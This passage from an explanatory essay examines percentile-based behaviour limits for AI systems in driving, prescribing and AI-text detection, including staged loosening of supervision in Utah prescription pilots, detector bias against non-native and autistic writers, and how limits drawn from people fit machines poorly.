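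In simulated games between agents, those trained to imitate human rounds all scored below the agent with the three principles. The imitator trained only on the best human rounds did worse than those trained on a wider range of rounds, probably because its training data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start.

The study supports predictability as an aim, but it also shows that an agent can be easier to coordinate with than a typical person. Rarity is only a rough guide to how predictable an action is. A car that stops completely at every stop sign is unusual but easy to predict. When two cars reach a junction together, waiting and going are both common, and each driver may be unsure what the other will do. A designer could therefore limit h directly and allow rare actions that leave the outcome clear. But the network that estimates h was trained on human rounds, so its estimates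 would be least reliable for behavior that people have never shown.

Another reason for limits is that there is little evidence about unusual actions, as with rarely used doses. Simulators help where the physics is well understood, as with braking on a dry road, but much less in predicting how people would respond to a car that behaves like no driver they have met, because the simulated people are modeled on records of responses to ordinary driving.

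### Ways to let improvements through

The simplest remedy is to drop the cut-off on the side where going further is an improvement. A one-sided limit on reaction time would forbid slow reactions and allow any fast one. A one-sided limit on inappropriate prescriptions would allow software with a 5% rate, but it would also allow software that never prescribes anything, so the designer needs another limit on patients left untreated. Many quantities, such as a drug dose, can be too low as well as too high. One-sided limits would not have helped with Move 37 either, because a move that humans are unlikely to play can be brilliant or a blunder.

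Where a system can check results before acting, designers can exempt actions that pass the check from the limits. Distelzweig and colleagues built a similar system for driving. Its rule-based planner generates 15 ordinary paths that follow the lane at different speeds, and predicts how each would turn out over the next four seconds. The car takes the best acceptable path. If every path would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, a self-play policy takes over. In the difficult scenes with recorded human drivers, this combination scored 52, compared with 37 for the self-play policy alone and 21 for the rule-based planner alone. Among very cautious simulated drivers, it did no better than the self-play policy.

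A similar exemption would permit emergency braking outside the comfort bounds, but it would be only as reliable as the check that triggers it. The planner's forecast assumes that other cars keep a constant speed, so the planner can misjudge a safe ordinary path as dangerous and hand over control unnecessarily. The self-play policy that takes over is not checked either.

For slower decisions, a system can send an unusual action to a person for review instead of refusing it. A pharmacist can spend five minutes checking a strange dose, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second, which is too fast for this kind of review. Even when there is time, reviewers tend to judge an action by what they would do themselves. If AlphaGo had needed approval from Go professionals, they might well have rejected Move 37, which they would play once in 10,000 games. Review works better when the system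 can give the reviewer evidence to examine, such as simulated results.

#### Widening the limits in stages

Designers can also start with a tight limit and loosen it as evidence accumulates. A braking limit could move from the 99th percentile to the 99.5th, and then further if outcomes in the newly permitted range are good. Each step needs a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one maneuver in 1,000 in the new range causes harm, a designer needs about 3,000 such maneuvers, none of them harmful. If the car brakes that hard in one cut-in out of 200, collecting them takes about 600,000 cut-ins.

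ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

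The pilot loosens supervision in stages, but at every stage the system can choose only from treatment pathways approved in advance, and it does not handle severe acne or prescribe pills. This order is sensible because the designers learn how reliable the system is on familiar decisions before anyone lets it make unfamiliar ones. But the samples are small. If none of the first 100 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and if none of the first 500 did, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Those bounds may be good enough for acne creams, but they would not be for insulin or opioids.

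Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. This rate measures how closely the system follows ordinary practice, but not who was right when the system and the clinicians disagreed. Any improvement on clinicians would have to be in those disagreements, and to find it, the reviewers would need to follow patients and compare how well their skin cleared.

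An earlier Utah pilot shows that looser supervision can be contentious even when the software only renews prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board urged officials to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The software's decisions generally matched those of physicians in the first five months, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since begun an independent review. The company should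 not be the one to judge whether its software is good enough for looser supervision, because it profits from that decision.

Small steps also cannot reach every improvement. Suppose a new dose would work much better than the usual one, but all the doses in between work worse than both. A careful designer moving toward it in small steps would see worse results and stop before reaching it. Finding such a dose requires a controlled trial that tests it directly, with the patients' consent and a rule for stopping early.

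## Use in other populations, places and times

A percentile limit describes the people whose behavior was recorded, but the system may operate among other people. Suppose a designer sets an upper limit at the 97.5th percentile of a population whose behavior follows a normal distribution. The limit is 1.96 standard deviations above the mean and flags 2.5% of behavior. In a second population with the same spread but a mean one standard deviation higher, the same limit is only 0.96 standard deviations above the mean and flags about 17% of behavior, including much that is ordinary by local standards. If the second population's mean is instead one standard deviation lower, the limit flags only 0.15% and misses behavior that is extreme there.

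A higher percentile makes the imbalance larger. A limit at the 99.9th percentile flags 0.1% of behavior in the population used to set it and 1.8% in the population with the higher mean, so the ratio rises from 7 to 18.

### Text detectors and non-native writers

Many AI-text detectors treat predictable wording as a sign that a machine wrote the text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged only 12% of them. They flagged 57% of the American essays once ChatGPT had simplified the vocabulary. Limited vocabulary therefore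 explains much of the gap.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured the same essays with a newer language model. The average surprise per token was 2.50 for the TOEFL essays (standard deviation 0.39) and 2.99 for the American ones (0.44). If both groups follow normal curves, a lower limit at the American pupils' 2.5th percentile would flag about 17% of the TOEFL essays, by the same calculation as above. The commercial detector Plagramme flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, but its scores were almost unrelated to surprise, so something other than surprise must explain that gap.

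In Czech, the difference in surprise is reversed. Essays by non-native writers averaged 3.48, compared with 3.19 for native pupils, probably because spelling and grammar errors outweighed the effect of a smaller vocabulary. Limits at the native pupils' 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles would flag 1.4% of the non-native essays for too little surprise and 12% for too much. The type of text matters even more. A lower limit at the 2.5th percentile of a Czech collection of mostly news and magazines would flag about 89% of human-written Wikipedia articles.

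Newer tests of detectors have produced widely different results. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT existed. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and 100% of the manuscripts, partly because the researchers applied one fixed threshold to very different scores. Commercial detectors seem to do better on purely human text. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as AI-written, though they made more mistakes when "mixed" labels also counted. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* mentions a study that found no false positives in 160 genuine student assignments, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%.

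Light AI editing is a bigger problem for these detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of lightly AI-edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Non-native writers who use AI to translate or polish their work may therefore face more accusations, even if the detectors no longer penalize their unaided English.

### Following distances in different countries

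Some driving limits would transfer between countries better than others. *Cross cultural analysis of car following dynamics* (2025) compared ten public datasets and found that most of the quantities it measured overlapped substantially, but that there were significant differences in headway and in time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide at their current speeds.

Wang, Zhu and Wang, in *Differences in Freeway Car Following*, found a median time gap of 1.73 seconds in Shanghai and 1.53 seconds in Ann Arbor, Michigan. But the Shanghai drivers followed more closely than the Ann Arbor drivers below 60 km/h and less closely above 100 km/h. A designer who lengthened every American time-gap limit by 13% to match the Shanghai median would therefore make the low-speed limits fit Shanghai drivers less well.

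The law also differs between countries. According to *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019), drivers in Germany risk a fine for a headway below 0.9 seconds, while police in Sweden use a threshold of one second. The paper fits a curve to headways from 1,341 car-following episodes in American traffic. By that curve, about 11% of the headways were below the German threshold and 17% below the Swedish one. A lower limit set at the American 5th percentile would be 0.74 seconds, so a car could meet it and still violate the thresholds in both countries.

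*Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares highway recordings from Germany, China and the United States. Most German speeds were between 15 and 45 m/s, while the Chinese and American ones were between 0 and 25 m/s. Some of this difference is probably due to congestion rather than national driving culture.

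### When the same number means something else

A limit can also fail in a new place because people there record things differently. The software MED.Safe compares the dose a clinician ordered with the dose a nurse recorded giving. Clinicians at Cincinnati Children's Hospital helped write its rules, which don't use percentiles. In *The Generalizability of a Medication Administration Discrepancy Detection System*, Kirkendall, Huth and colleagues (2020) tried it at a second hospital, in North Carolina. In the neonatal intensive care unit there, it reported discrepancies in 59.3% of insulin records, compared with 4.3% in Cincinnati.

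Most of the excess arose because doctors at the second hospital often ordered a range, such as 1 to 10 units an hour, and let nurses adjust the dose within it. MED.Safe read only the lower number, so it treated 4 units an hour as a discrepancy. A software update corrected a separate fault in how the hospital's database stored changed orders, but the insulin rate stayed at 59.3%. For five of the nine drugs used in the unit, the rates were within one percentage point of Cincinnati's, so a test limited to those drugs would have missed the problem.

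Bench2Drive misapplied nuPlan's bounds by measuring motion differently. A percentile limit computed from ordered doses would fail in the same way if the software misread the orders. Recomputing the limit from local records would hide the error without fixing it, because the new limit would be a percentile of misread numbers.

### Legitimate differences and bad habits

In *Identifying Patterns of Clinical Interest in Clinicians' Treatment Preferences*, MacKenna, Curtis and colleagues (2022) searched three months of prescriptions in England for drugs that were rare nationally but common in a few areas. Pericyazine made up 0.6% of antipsychotic prescriptions in England but 24.1% in Norwich. Norwich issued less than 1% of the country's antipsychotic prescriptions but about a third of its pericyazine. Promazine, another antipsychotic, made up 1.1% of prescriptions nationally and 29.9% in Bolton.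 Prescribing software that excluded any drug that made up less than 1% of prescriptions in its class would reject pericyazine if trained on national records but accept it if trained on Norwich's.

MacKenna and colleagues do not judge whether the prescriptions were appropriate. They note that each drug had appeared in the local formulary, the list of drugs recommended to clinicians in an area, and that hospital specialists usually start antipsychotic treatment. A formulary explains a prescribing habit but does not show that the habit is good. A 2014 review found only five suitable studies of pericyazine in schizophrenia. The evidence was too poor to establish whether the drug worked, and it had more side effects than newer drugs.

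The size of a deviation does not show whether it is justified. Hopcroft, Massey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Identification of Unusual Prescribing Behavior*, ranked each area's prescribing by how many standard deviations it was from the national mean. In Devon, levofloxacin made up 29% of prescriptions for its class of antibiotics, against an average of 5%. This put Devon 6.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the local formulary recommended the drug as a first choice. Devon was also 8.0 standard deviations above the mean for gluten-free pasta, because of four prescriptions. National advice was not to prescribe it at all, so the local team began investigating how they had come about.

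Judging a local difference means looking for its cause. A useful start is to compare similar cases, such as patients with the same illness or drivers in equally heavy traffic. Circumstances explain the difference if it disappears in that comparison. Otherwise, the next step is to compare outcomes, which for pericyazine would mean following similar patients on different drugs. The right answer may also depend on the patient's history. Hopcroft and colleagues point out that doctors may be reluctant to change a treatment on which someone has been stable for years, so software could reasonably continue pericyazine for an existing patient but never start a new patient on it.

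An AI also has more reason to follow a local custom if the custom works because other people follow it. If drivers in one town always let oncoming traffic turn first, an automated car should probably expect this and do the same, even if the opposite custom would work just as well elsewhere. There is much less reason to copy a local habit of following other cars closely, because the automated car still needs the same distance to stop.

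### Separate limits, reweighting and recalibration

A reference interval for a blood test usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people, and for many tests medical laboratories use separate intervals for men and women or for adults and children. Separate intervals work well when the groups differ for biological reasons, but they require more data. An upper bound on the 97.5th percentile with 95% confidence requires at least 119 people per group by Wilks's formula, so ten groups require 1,190.

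Laboratories also select healthy people before computing an interval, which keeps common diseases out of it. A designer who computes a separate headway limit for teenage drivers has no such filter, so the limit will accept the short headways that teenagers often keep. Separate limits also require identifying each person's group. One student may not want to disclose their first language to a text detector, and another may falsely claim to be a non-native speaker to get a looser limit.

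Reweighting makes the records resemble the population in which the system will work. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 records come from one group and 1,000 from another, but the system will serve both equally. The designer gives each record from the smaller group nine times the weight of one from the larger group. Estimates from the weighted records are then only about as precise as estimates from 3,600 equally weighted ones.

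Reweighting also leaves the groups unequal. If the means of two equally large groups are one standard deviation apart, a limit at the 97.5th percentile of the combined population flags 2.5% overall, but about 0.4% of one group and 4.6% of the other.

Recalibration adjusts an existing model or limit using a small amount of local data. Lu and colleagues split a driving model into a part shared across countries and a part that reflects local habits. They trained it on German data, then readjusted the local part with 1.33% of the Chinese data or 2.2% of the American data. The error in time to collision fell from 5.5 to 1.8 seconds in China and from 5.3 to 0.42 seconds in the United States. Recalibration reduced the error in acceleration in China but raised it in the United States, from 0.40 to 0.46 m/s². The study tested how well the model reproduced typical highway driving, so it is weak evidence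 about the extremes, where a limit would be set.

A simpler recalibration keeps the shape of the original distribution and estimates only the local mean and standard deviation. If the distribution is normal, 100 independent local observations are enough to estimate the 99th percentile to within about 0.4 standard deviations, with 95% confidence. Estimating it from the local tail alone would take far more observations. However, the recalibrated estimate is wrong if extreme behavior is more common in the new place than the original shape implies.

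### People missing from the records

A percentile limit can work badly for a small group without affecting the overall results. If a group accounts for 1% of behavior, a limit at the 99th percentile can flag everything its members do and still flag only 1% overall. For example, an automated car programmed for walking speeds between the 1st and 99th percentiles could predict the wrong speed for almost everyone who uses a walking frame.

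Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran an AI-text detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. A developer who checked only the overall rate of 1.7% would have missed this gap. The gap remained when the researchers cut longer posts to 300 words (1.7% against 1.2%). This is weak evidence about current tools, because the detector dates from 2019 and a forum is a rough guide to who is autistic.

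Neither reweighting nor recalibration can help a group with no records. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fall short in places without local data, such as remote rural areas. A few records help only a little. Al Ali and colleagues could use only 29 essays by proficient non-native writers of Czech, and the largest of 29 values has only about an even chance of exceeding the true 97.5th percentile. Designers may have to pay to collect more records from small groups. Until they have them, a person should review flagged cases from those groups when time allows.

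### Change over time

A limit that fits at first can stop fitting as behavior changes. A sudden change in the share of flagged actions is a useful warning. If a limit is expected to flag 1% of actions and flags 3% of the next 1,000, chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause could be a change in behavior, a change in who is using the system or a measurement error. Volatile markets can also raise the rate when nothing is wrong.

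Recomputing the limit from recent records is risky if AI systems produced some of them. Earlier sections described how a limit can loosen when automated cars exceed it. It can also tighten as cautious AI systems become common, so that ordinary human behavior is classed as extreme. Suppose AI systems produce a share s of the records and never come near the upper cut-off. A cut-off that excludes 1% of the combined records then excludes 1%/(1 − s) of human behavior, which is 2% if half the records come from AI and 10% if nine tenths do.

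It is increasingly hard to know which text records are human. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* finds that many applicants now submit AI-written essays. Park and colleagues found that professional editing changed detectors' scores less in manuscripts from 2023 to 2025 than in earlier ones. They suggest that recent writing already resembles the style the detectors were trained on. Some authors may have picked up that style from reading AI text, and others may have used AI on their manuscripts before sending them to the editors, but the scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

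Filtering the records with an AI-text detector would bring back the original bias. If the detector wrongly removes more essays by non-native writers than by native writers, the remaining "human" records will underrepresent non-native writers, and the next cut-off will suit their writing even less. It is better to label each record's source at creation. Designers can also keep an archive from before AI use was common, though it will slowly go out of date as people change. Comparing each new cut-off with the archive would at least reveal gradual drift that comparisons with last year's cut-off would miss.

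### From people to machines

Applying human limits to machines is the largest change of population, because a limit that suits a person depends on human abilities. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* describes a driving controller whose reward for headway is highest at about 1.3 seconds, the most common headway in its human data. Huang and colleagues collected human headways to guide robot drivers and found an average of 1.42 seconds on highways. Whether such a headway is safe for software depends on how quickly the software reacts and how hard it may brake.

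Suppose two cars travel at the same speed v, and the car in front brakes at a. The car behind reacts after t seconds and brakes at b, which is no greater than a. To avoid a collision, it needs a headway of at least

t + (v/2) · (1/b − 1/a).

The table assumes that the car in front brakes at the dry-road limit of 7.06 m/s².

| Car behind | Headway needed at 50 km/h | Headway needed at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
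| Person who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 7.06 m/s² | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Software that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 7.06 m/s² | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Software that reacts in 0.5 s but may brake at only 4.41 m/s² | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

A headway of 1.3 seconds is more than twice what the software needs if it can brake fully. If a hard limit holds its braking to the human 99th percentile, the same headway leads to a collision at 120 km/h. The person in the table would also crash at 1.3 seconds, but drivers can often see past the car in front and brake early, and the car in front seldom brakes that hard. Two limits taken from the same drivers can therefore be dangerous together in a machine that lacks their other habits.

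Software can also have weaknesses that people do not share. If driving software takes three seconds to recognize an overturned truck, it needs a longer following distance or a lower speed than anyone would choose from records of human driving. Engineers can find such weaknesses only by testing the software.

Human work rates can also be poor limits for software. A pharmacist may check 30 prescriptions an hour because attention fades at higher speeds. Software does not tire, so the same limit could be needlessly slow. But if a person has to review its output, a safe rate depends on how much that person can review. A limit on each copy of a program also doesn't cap the total. If the limit is 200 emails a day because no clerk sends more, 1,000 copies can each stay within it and together send 200,000.

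Copies of one program also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 pharmacists has a 0.1% chance of misreading the label of a new drug. If their mistakes are independent, about one of them will misread it, and ten almost certainly won't. If there is instead a 0.1% chance that 1,000 copies of a program all misread the label together, the expected number of mistakes is still one, but either every copy misreads it or none does. A limit on each copy's behavior cannot prevent this if the misreading leads to a dose within the normal range. Hospitals could reduce the damage by using several independently developed programs, or by trying each new version on a few patients before installing it everywhere.
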